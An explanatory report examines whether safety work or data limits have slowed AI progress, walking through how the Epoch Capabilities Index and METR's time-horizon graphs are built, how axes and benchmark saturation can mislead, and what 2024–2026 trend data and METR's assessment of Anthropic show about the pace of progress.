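# Whether safety concerns or data limits have measurably slowed AI progress

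## What does it mean for AI progress to slow, and how is progress graphed?

AI progress usually means improvement in what the best AI systems can do. Researchers measure it by giving successive systems the same tests and plotting the results against release dates. Observers have given several reasons to expect a slowdown: developers may run short of human-written text to train on, models make erratic mistakes and lose old skills when they learn new ones, and safety work may delay or weaken models. Graphs of test results can help researchers judge whether any of these factors has slowed progress.

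### How developers build and test a language model

Most of the systems in question are large language models, programs that produce text one small fragment at a time. A model contains billions of adjustable numbers, and training means adjusting them. In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs the model over a very large amount of text and has it predict each next fragment. After each prediction, an algorithm changes the numbers slightly so that the model would have given the actual next fragment a higher probability. Because the text itself contains the correct answers, nobody has to label it, and developers can use as much as they can find. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use, because it may well continue a question with a second question.

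Post-training is the training after pretraining that shapes a model's skills and behaviour. Developers train the model on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. RL is easiest on verifiable tasks, where a computer can check the result, such as a sum with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests. Much safety training also happens at this stage.

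A reasoning model is one that developers have trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, starts its series for reasoning models at that date. As Epoch AI points out in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), developers were also using more reinforcement learning and spending more computation on each answer over the same few months, so a change in a graph around that date could have several causes.

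A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and each one covers a fairly narrow range of ability. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, and 1% on the OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. GSM8K could therefore show little further improvement, and the OTIS Mock AIME had barely begun to show any. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when it no longer separates the best models, which tends to happen within a few years of its release and sometimes within months. A graph covering a longer period therefore has to combine many benchmarks or use tasks that range from trivial to very long. The two best-known graphs of AI progress each use a different one of these methods.

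### Four things that "slowdown" can mean

The frontier at a given date is the best score any model has reached by then. The public frontier counts only models that outsiders can test. The frontier can never fall, so a slowdown, in the strict sense, is a lasting decrease in the rate at which it rises. A single weak release is poor evidence of a slowdown because it leaves the frontier flat only until a better model arrives.

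People mean different things when they say AI progress has slowed. Some mean that the slope on a graph of progress has fallen. Others mean that progress has fallen short of a forecast, or that it is slower than it would have been without some cause, which is called a counterfactual slowdown. People also often point to something that models still do badly and infer that progress is running out.

A hypothetical example shows how these claims differ. Suppose the frontier on some index stands at 100 at the start of 2030 and rises by ten points a year, reaching 140 at the start of 2034. Progress has not slowed in the strict sense, because the slope is constant. If a bank had forecast 150 for 2034, progress fell ten points short of the forecast, but that may only mean the bank was too optimistic. Now suppose developers were short of text the whole time, and with plenty of it the frontier would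 have risen by twelve points a year, to 148. That is a counterfactual slowdown of two points a year, and nobody could detect it from the index scores alone, because they record only what happened with the shortage. Finally, suppose the best model misread three in ten clock faces in 2030 and still does in 2034. That is a real weakness that has not improved at all, even though the index rose by forty points.

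If the last two readings were instead 124 and 128, the slope would drop from ten points a year to four. This would be a slowdown even if progress beat a more pessimistic bank's forecast of 125.

The four claims need different evidence. The graph alone can show whether the slope has fallen, if it has enough points. Showing a shortfall also requires a dated forecast to compare with the graph. Showing a counterfactual slowdown requires an estimate of how progress would have gone without the supposed cause, for instance from an experiment that trains models with and without it. A weakness is relevant to the trend only if it affects the score being graphed, which has to be shown separately from the fact that the weakness persists.

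### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks to place models on a single scale of general capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), written at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, introduced the method.

The raw material is a table of scores, with models down the side and benchmarks along the top. Ho and colleagues had 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, so about four cells in five were empty. Averaging each row would be useless, since a model that had taken only easy tests would look brilliant. Instead they supposed that every score follows from three quantities:

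$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model *m*, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. The function $\sigma$ is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped and runs from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. The score rises steeply with capability if they are all about equally hard, and gradually if they range from easy to very hard.

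A hypothetical benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 130 should score 12% on it, one at 140 should score 50%, one at 150 88%, and one at 160 98%. The same ten-point gain in capability raises the score by 38 percentage points in the middle of the curve but by only ten near the top, which is how the formula represents saturation.

A computer starts from neutral values for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes, then adjusts them all together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones, by least squares with a small penalty on extreme values. Fitting everything together allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark. In Epoch AI's table, Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, has a score of 70% on GSM8K but no score on the OTIS Mock AIME, while GPT-5, OpenAI's model from August 2025, has 87%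 on the Mock AIME but no score on GSM8K. GPT-4o mini has scores on both, with 91% on GSM8K and 7% on the Mock AIME. Models like it link the difficulties of the two benchmarks, which puts Llama 2 and GPT-5 on the same scale. Ho and colleagues dropped any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, since it would add little to the overlap.

The formula uses only the gap between capability and difficulty, so adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Doubling them all and halving the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. Two values therefore have to be fixed to set the scale. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.65. Epoch AI prefers rounder numbers for the published index, so it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According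 to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, these two scores therefore have no uncertainty of their own, and the interval around any other model's score describes its position relative to them.

The gap between those two models is therefore 20 ECI points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7% on the Mock AIME and 1% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of mathematics problems, while GPT-5 scored 87% and 25%. The scale has no maximum, and Epoch AI may revisit the anchors as new models and benchmarks come in.

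Measuring the pace of progress depends more on the distances between scores than on their ranking. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that test results may show that one model is better than another without showing by how much, and that "how fast?" has no answer until the vertical axis has meaningful distances. The ECI gets its distances from the logistic curve. On a given benchmark, a ten-point rise multiplies the odds of success by the same factor wherever it falls on the scale (about 7.4 in the invented example above), and in that sense a rise from 100 to 110 equals a rise from 140 to 150. This equality rests on an assumption about the curve's shape, not a discovery about intelligence, but it makes changes in slope interpretable. Epoch AI's *FAQ* advises treating the absolute slope as meaningless and reading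 a relative change in it as faster or slower progress.

Epoch AI draws the trend by fitting a straight line through the models that set a record on release. It adds a 90% prediction interval around the line, the band in which the next record-setting model should fall if the trend continues. To calculate the band, Epoch AI refits the line to 500 resampled versions of the data, adds the usual scatter of models around the line, and keeps the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. About one in ten new record-setting models should land outside the band even if the trend hasn't changed, so a single point below it is only a hint of a slowdown. It takes several points to establish a trend break, a date at which the slope or level shifts by more than the usual scatter.

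### The time horizon

The other graph comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the graph with 170 tasks, nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take seconds, such as picking the shell script from a list of four file names. Finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and rewriting a slow trading program to run thirty times faster takes eight hours.

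To get those durations, METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks and timed them. It took the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours. Where it had no successful attempt to use, researchers estimated the time. The professionals came to each task without background, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or freelancer, since somebody who already knew the project would need less time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, expanded the set to 228 tasks, 31 of them at eight hours or more, though only five of those long tasks have measured human times. A further update in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), added much longer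 and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The AI model then attempts every task several times, typically six or eight, and each run counts as a pass or a fail. To these results METR fits another logistic curve, in the notation of METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026):

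$$p=\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h-\log t)\big)$$

Here *t* is the human time for the task and *p* is the chance that the model succeeds. The fit finds two numbers for each model: $\beta$, which sets how sharply success drops as tasks get longer, and *h*, the 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the chance of success is one half. The formula resembles Epoch AI's but differs in one large way, because METR bases a task's difficulty on human time, while the ECI infers it from the models' own scores. METR's version works only to the extent that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) relaxes this assumption.

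The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which is $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours and a $\beta$ of 1 has an 80% horizon of one hour. It should succeed on one in five sixteen-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a $\beta$ between about 0.8 and 1.

A model's time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works on them; AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance on each two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on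 the rest. A task's length must also come from one connected piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

To measure the pace of progress, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The doubling time is the logarithm of 2 divided by the line's slope. If the natural logarithm of the horizon rises by 1.39 a year, the doubling time is 0.69/1.39, or half a year. They trust the slope more than any single model's horizon, because unusually easy tasks would raise every model's estimate together and barely change the slope.

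### Why the axis matters

On a linear axis, equal distances represent equal amounts, so one hour is as far from two as 15 hours is from 16. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so one hour is as far from two as eight is from 16. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals therefore forms a straight line on a logarithmic axis. On a linear axis its curve steepens because each doubling adds twice as much as the one before, even though the doubling time stays the same.

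The choice of axis can also hide a slowdown. In this invented series the horizon doubles every six months for two years and then only every twelve:

| Month | Horizon (hours) | Hours gained over the past year | Doublings over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – |
| 12 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 24 | 16 | 12 | 2 |
| 36 | 32 | 16 | 1 |
| 48 | 64 | 32 | 1 |

The pace of growth in time horizons is usually measured by doubling time, so a slowdown means that the doubling time has lengthened. In this example, the pace halves at month 24, and the line on a logarithmic axis becomes visibly less steep there. A linear graph of yearly readings keeps getting steeper, because the horizon gains 16 hours after gaining 12 the year before, and a reader would mistake this for acceleration. A horizon that grew by exactly ten hours every year would look steady on a linear axis even though its doubling time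 kept lengthening.

The ECI trend belongs on an ordinary axis because the index's points already correspond to multiples of the odds. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale closely tracks the logarithm of the time horizon, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points went with roughly one doubling of the horizon. If that relation holds, a straight ECI line and a constant doubling time describe much the same pattern, and a general slowdown should flatten the ECI line and lengthen the doubling time.

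## Do the published trends show a slowdown?

The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has had only one long flat stretch since the start of 2023. GPT-4 scored 126.2 on its release in March 2023, and no model beat it for fifty weeks, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 at the end of February 2024.

Both scores are uncertain. Epoch AI gives 90% intervals of 120.8 to 130.1 for GPT-4 and 122.1 to 128.9 for Claude 3 Opus. If GPT-4's true score was near the bottom of its interval, the frontier probably advanced by several points that year, but if it was near the top, Claude 3 Opus did not advance the frontier.

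The flat year also followed a steep one. In an earlier version of the index that reaches further back, Epoch AI scored GPT-3.5 at 118.6 in March 2022 and GPT-4 at 125.8 a year later. Over the two years to February 2024, the frontier gained about eight points, an average of four a year. Either a general slowdown or one unusually strong model that rivals needed a year to match would produce this pattern. The flat period didn't last. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the record to 130.0 by June 2024, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 136.6 on 12 September, a larger gain in twelve weeks than in the previous fifteen months.

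### The ECI since reasoning models

In September 2026 Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the index. The line for ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises by 6 points a year. The line for 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, rises by 14 points a year. The reasoning line also begins with a jump, starting almost five points above the non-reasoning line.

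The 6-point figure probably overstates progress in the earlier period. Half of the ten non-reasoning models came out after o1-mini and set records only among non-reasoning models. The overall frontier rose by 3.8 points between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or about 3 points a year.

| Date | Best model so far | ECI | Gain since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | – |
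| End of 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 16.5 |
| End of 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 12.4 |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 19 (in ten months) |

The frontier gained four points fewer in 2025 than in 2024, but the 2024 gain included the one-off jump, so the difference alone doesn't show a slowdown. Progress was also uneven over shorter periods. The frontier rose only from 147.1 to 150.3 between OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 Pro in October, a rate of under 7 points a year. Over the next six and a half months it gained 11.4 points, a rate of about 21 a year.

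There was another lull in the summer of 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on 9 June, and no model had beaten it in the data Epoch AI collected on 1 September. By the end of August the frontier was about two and a half points below the trend line. Then OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 169, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 when it was released on 9 November, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, of 11 November 2026. Six days later, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record.

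The September line, extended to that week, gives 168, with a 90% prediction interval that reaches about 174. The November records are therefore at the top of the range predicted from the faster trend. Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index as new scores arrive, which can move a model's score by about a point (Gemini 3 Pro went from 154.0 to 153.1 between two versions), but a change of that size would not bring 174 down to 168.

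### Epoch AI's test for a change of pace

Two lines can always fit past data at least as well as one, even if the pace never changed. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, which Epoch AI published in April 2026, therefore judged each candidate curve by how well it predicted models left out of the fit. The researchers fitted a curve to the earliest models, measured its error in predicting later ones, then added one more model to the fit and repeated the process. For the ECI, the first round used models up to June 2024. They decided in advance that the main measure would be the average error over the following six months.

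They applied this to four measures of capability:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- a mathematics index that they built from several benchmarks, including FrontierMath and the OTIS Mock AIME
- an index that they built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools

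The simplest of the eight candidate curves was a single straight line. Another had separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a third was a line with at most one bend, placed at the date that best fit the data. The other five all steepen over time: a line with a small logarithmic boost, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

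Progress had clearly accelerated on the first three measures. The separate lines predicted best overall, and they showed reasoning models making a one-off jump and then following a trend two to three times as steep. Several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI does not claim to know the exact growth rate. The conclusion held when the researchers counted only the main numbered releases, and when they weighted every calendar day equally so that a burst of releases would not be mistaken for faster progress.

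The choice of candidate curves limits how well the study could detect a slowdown. Epoch AI constrained the quadratic and logarithmic curves so that they could not bend downwards, and the power law and exponential could only bend upwards. A gradual slowdown could therefore have appeared only if the single straight line fit best or if a second segment was flatter than the first. The second segment was much steeper, which is good evidence against a lasting slowdown up to early 2026, but the study was poorly suited to detecting a mild one in the last few months of its data.

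WeirdML V2 was the exception. A single straight line predicted its scores best, which means improvement neither sped up nor slowed down. Epoch AI suggests this may be because developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at problems that allow so few attempts and no tools. It also warns that the benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change in slope could have gone undetected.

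Epoch AI also cautions that the three measures that accelerated lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where many tasks have answers that can be checked, so other abilities may not have sped up as much. METR's November 2026 update included some work that is harder to check. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results come from a single date, so they cannot show whether progress on such work has slowed. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks as well.

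### METR's doubling times

METR's estimates of how fast the time horizon grows have become much quicker since it first published its graph.

| Published | Basis | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Models since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | Models since 2023, old tasks | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| January 2026 | Models since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | 6.9 times |
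| January 2026 | Models since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | Updated set with longer tasks | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Some of the apparent speedup comes from changes to the tests. METR's estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 when it revised its tasks, and the 95% intervals overlap (129 to 211 days for the old tasks, 107 to 161 for the new). But the old tasks alone also show shorter doubling times for recent models: 196 days since 2019, 165 since 2023 and 109 since 2024.

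The table supports the conclusion that the doubling time has stayed well below the original seven months, but it is weak evidence of a recent slowdown. The doubling time rises from 89 days to 3.6 months (about 110 days) in the last two rows. However, the 89-day figure covers a short period and few models, METR gave no interval for it, and the November estimate uses different tasks.

Comparing the horizons of single models can be similarly misleading. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That is 1.2 doublings in nine months, or nearly eight months per doubling. But the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's old set had few tasks hard enough to test it. If its true horizon was 5.3 hours,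 the rise to 27 hours was 2.3 doublings, or about one every four months.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis treating the human completion times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not rule out one bias that would affect the doubling time. If more skilled people did METR's harder tasks, their times would understate how much harder those tasks were.

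Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, made forecasts that allow another comparison. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. In January Cotra guessed 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By March, with Claude Opus 4.6 already at about 12 hours, Cotra thought that guess was much too low. The November figure of 27 hours comes from a different set of tasks, but it is close to the original guess and above the old trend. Progress did not fall short on either comparison.

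### Is the curve an S?

The best argument that growth in time horizons was already slowing came from Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. They took 15 frontier models from METR's data, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted an S-shaped curve to their horizons:

$$h(t)=\gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 t+\delta_2)$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon, $t$ is the release date and $\gamma$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. The steepest point, called the inflection point, fell on 6 June 2025. On this curve the proportional growth rate is

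$$\frac{1}{h}\frac{dh}{dt}=\delta_1\left(1-\frac{h}{\gamma}\right)$$

so growth looks exponential while $h$ is small, has lost half its proportional pace by the inflection point, and then fades towards zero. If the curve were right, the doubling time would already have lengthened considerably by mid-2025.

The S-curve fit closely, with a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They fitted their curve to the horizons in minutes and measured the errors in minutes, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a 10% miss the same weight whether the horizon is ten minutes or three hours. Their curve also has one more adjustable parameter, and they judged both curves on the same data they used for fitting.

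They also offer a reason to expect an S-curve. In a second model, they treat overall capability as the product of two technologies, the base model and its reasoning, each following its own S-curve. Their fit to the data puts the inflection point in November 2024 for the base model and June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's trend until about July 2026 and then flattens. When one technology levels off, a new one can keep the total rising, and they prove that a series of such S-curves multiplied together grows roughly exponentially and then stops. On this view, anyone who extends an exponential line is assuming another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

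METR rejects S-curves for a different reason. It sees no sign that growth is slowing, and because the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, small changes in the data can greatly change the fitted ceiling.

The S-curve can be tested directly against later models. A curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. On the old task set, METR estimated time horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, released that August. A curve with its inflection point between them in June should level off at three to four and a half hours. Ge and colleagues did not include Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five days after the last model in their fit. METR estimated its horizon at 289 minutes on the same tasks, already above that range, although the interval was very wide (110 to 1,268 minutes). Claude Opus 4.6 followed at about 12 hours,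 and by November public models had reached 27 hours.

The two-part model does better, but its forecast also seems to have been too low. Starting from 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and doubling every seven months gives about six hours by July 2026. Reasoning would then be near its inflection point and could contribute at most one more doubling, which suggests a final level of very roughly 12 hours. The 27-hour figure is much higher, although it comes from a different set of tasks. The November ECI records also came after the date at which the model's curve flattens.

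These failures don't refute the general argument, since exponential growth in any real technology must eventually end, and anybody can fit a new S-curve to the newer data and get a later inflection point. Ge and colleagues presented their curve as a plausible alternative and asked for tests against later data. Those tests have contradicted the curves they published, and no comparable fit to the newer models yet puts the inflection point in the past.

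### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The trends discussed so far all describe models that outsiders can test. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also drew on internal models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing employees and reviewing data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

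METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. All of these estimates are above 1, so none suggests a slowdown.

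The figure fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the all-developer figure a poor guide to Anthropic's own progress.

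As a rough check, the frontier on Epoch AI's public scores rose about 15 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, and about 22 points a year from there to Claude Fable 5.2. The ratio is 1.5, close to METR's all-developer figure. Stopping at Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 lowers it to 1.2, so much of the apparent acceleration on public models depends on the November records. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, similarly notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up with Anthropic's Mythos model and otherwise an unchanged pace. The internal models make that reading hard to defend.

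The cause of the acceleration is less certain. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) stresses that METR cited no decisive evidence on this point.

Under Anthropic's safety policy, "dramatic acceleration" requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, though Cotra did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. The published numbers are compatible with that claim but don't establish it, since the interval around the estimate of 1.9 extends well below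 2.

Outsiders cannot check much of the underlying evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The redactions matter most for judging what might slow progress next, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. A serious shortage of training data would be such a bottleneck, so METR's conclusion is evidence against a shortage at Anthropic. However, readers cannot see the analysis behind that conclusion.

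## When does a graph mislead about the pace of progress?

A graph of test results can flatten or steepen even when models are improving at a steady pace. This can happen because of the tests themselves or because of how analysts handle the scores.

### Tests that run out of hard questions

A percentage score cannot rise above 100, so steady improvement produces an S-shaped line. In this invented example, the best model's ability rises by ten points every year on a scale like the ECI. The model takes two tests, one with a difficulty of 135 and the other 165, and both have a slope of 0.2.

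| Year | Ability | Score on easier test | Score on harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 5% | 0% |
| 1 | 130 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 140 | 73% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 150 | 95% | 5% |
| 4 | 160 | 99.3% | 27% |
| 5 | 170 | 99.9% | 73% |

On the easier test alone, progress appears to peak in year 2 and stop by year 5. On the harder test, scores barely change for three years and then progress seems to speed up sharply. Real scores are ambiguous in the same way. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records a gain of 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Models may have started improving faster, or they may only have reached the steep part of the curve.

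Converting each score *p* to log odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, corrects this, because the log odds rise by 2 every year on both tests. The ECI's formula does much the same thing. The conversion becomes unreliable for scores near 100% if some questions are faulty. If the answer key were wrong for 2% of the easier test's questions, no model could be expected to score above 98%, and the log odds would rise by 1.7, 1.0 and 0.2 over the last three years instead of by 2 each year.

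The number of faulty questions therefore matters, and one widely repeated figure is probably misleading. Stanford HAI reports rates of invalid questions from 2% on MMLU Math to 42% on GSM8K. The 42% can hardly be a share of the whole test, since GPT-4 scored 92% on it. The chart's axis is labeled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty. On that reading, reviewers confirmed 21 faulty questions in a test of about 1,300. That many could obscure differences in the last couple of percentage points but could not make scores level off at 60%.

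### How common is saturation?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and are close to the highest achievable. It calls a benchmark stagnated when the scores no longer reliably separate the top models but are not close to that maximum. A plateau might reflect a real stall in progress if the benchmark is stagnated, but a saturated benchmark can no longer measure progress.

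They measured how tightly the top five models cluster:

$$S=e^{-R^2},\qquad R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\text{SE}}$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is how much the gap between them might vary by chance. *S* approaches 1 as the gap shrinks to zero. They applied this to 60 text-based benchmarks, most of which came from developers' own reports between 2022 and 2025. *S* was at least 0.7, which they count as high saturation, on 29 of the benchmarks, and at least 0.9 on 14.

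Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, although that difference alone was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions private made no measurable difference, but only eight of the 60 benchmarks had private questions. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were no less prone to saturation than multiple-choice ones. Tests in several languages looked more durable mainly because they were newer. Tests written by experts held up better than crowdsourced ones.

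The headline figure of nearly half depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate chance variation. They treat a test of *n* questions as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$, to stop test size from dominating the result. For example, if the best model scores 90% on a 1,000-question test and the fifth-best scores 87%, their method gives *S* = 0.87, which is high saturation, while the ordinary standard error gives 0.01, which is almost none. Because test size also enters the formula directly, the link between larger tests and lower saturation is partly built in.

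The index also ignores the second condition, because it treats the best score so far as the maximum. Five models tied at 30% would look as saturated as five tied at 99%. In a presentation of the study, Akhtar and Reuel cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as a case where models clustered well below the maximum score until a technical advance separated them again. Flat scores are therefore no evidence about pace when they are near the maximum, and only weak evidence of a stall when they are far below it, until harder or larger tests also show a stall.

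Scores can also bunch together because competitors are catching up with the best models, even as those models improve. On Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between models' answers, the top four developers were within 25 points of each other in March 2026, compared with 97 points a year earlier, according to Stanford HAI. The leading score still rose from 1,322 to 1,503 over three years.

### Whether human time measures difficulty

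METR's graph has no ceiling at 100%, but it relies on the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds the same amount of difficulty. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this using results from 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. They fitted a curve whose steepness could vary.

The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes because tasks that take people longer in that range aren't much harder for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. While the best models' horizons are in a flat part of the curve, small gains in ability should add whole doublings, and the graph should look too steep. After that, the graph should become less steep even if ability keeps rising at the same rate.

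METR's published line largely avoids this problem, though only by accident. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, those estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), better than their own corrected horizons did. METR's straight-line assumption seems to have averaged out the kink, so the line tracks ability well even where its values in minutes are wrong. The methods give nearly the same results for the strongest models, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

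A graph of time horizons could mislead for tasks longer than about 30 hours, where Nguyen and Fithian's data stop. Beyond that length, difficulty may not rise with human time in the same way. If it rises faster, the time horizon will grow more slowly even if models keep improving at the same pace. Plotting the estimated difficulty of each long task against its human time would show whether this happens.

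The estimates of how long tasks take humans are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis changed doubling times by less than 10%, which is less than 11 days for a doubling time of 3.6 months, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. Doubling times are more stable because errors common to all tasks shift the whole line without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that stronger professionals did the harder tasks, which would mean that true growth is faster than the graph shows.

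Similar evidence comes from *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies METR's approach to a separate suite of machine-learning problems. It finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, with a 95% interval of 3.8 to 5.8, fairly close to METR's estimate of 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models since 2023. The pace is similar even though the horizons themselves differ by factors of three to six. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 38 hours on WeirdML and 12 hours on METR's tasks, while GPT-4 has 24 minutes on WeirdML and about four minutes on METR's.

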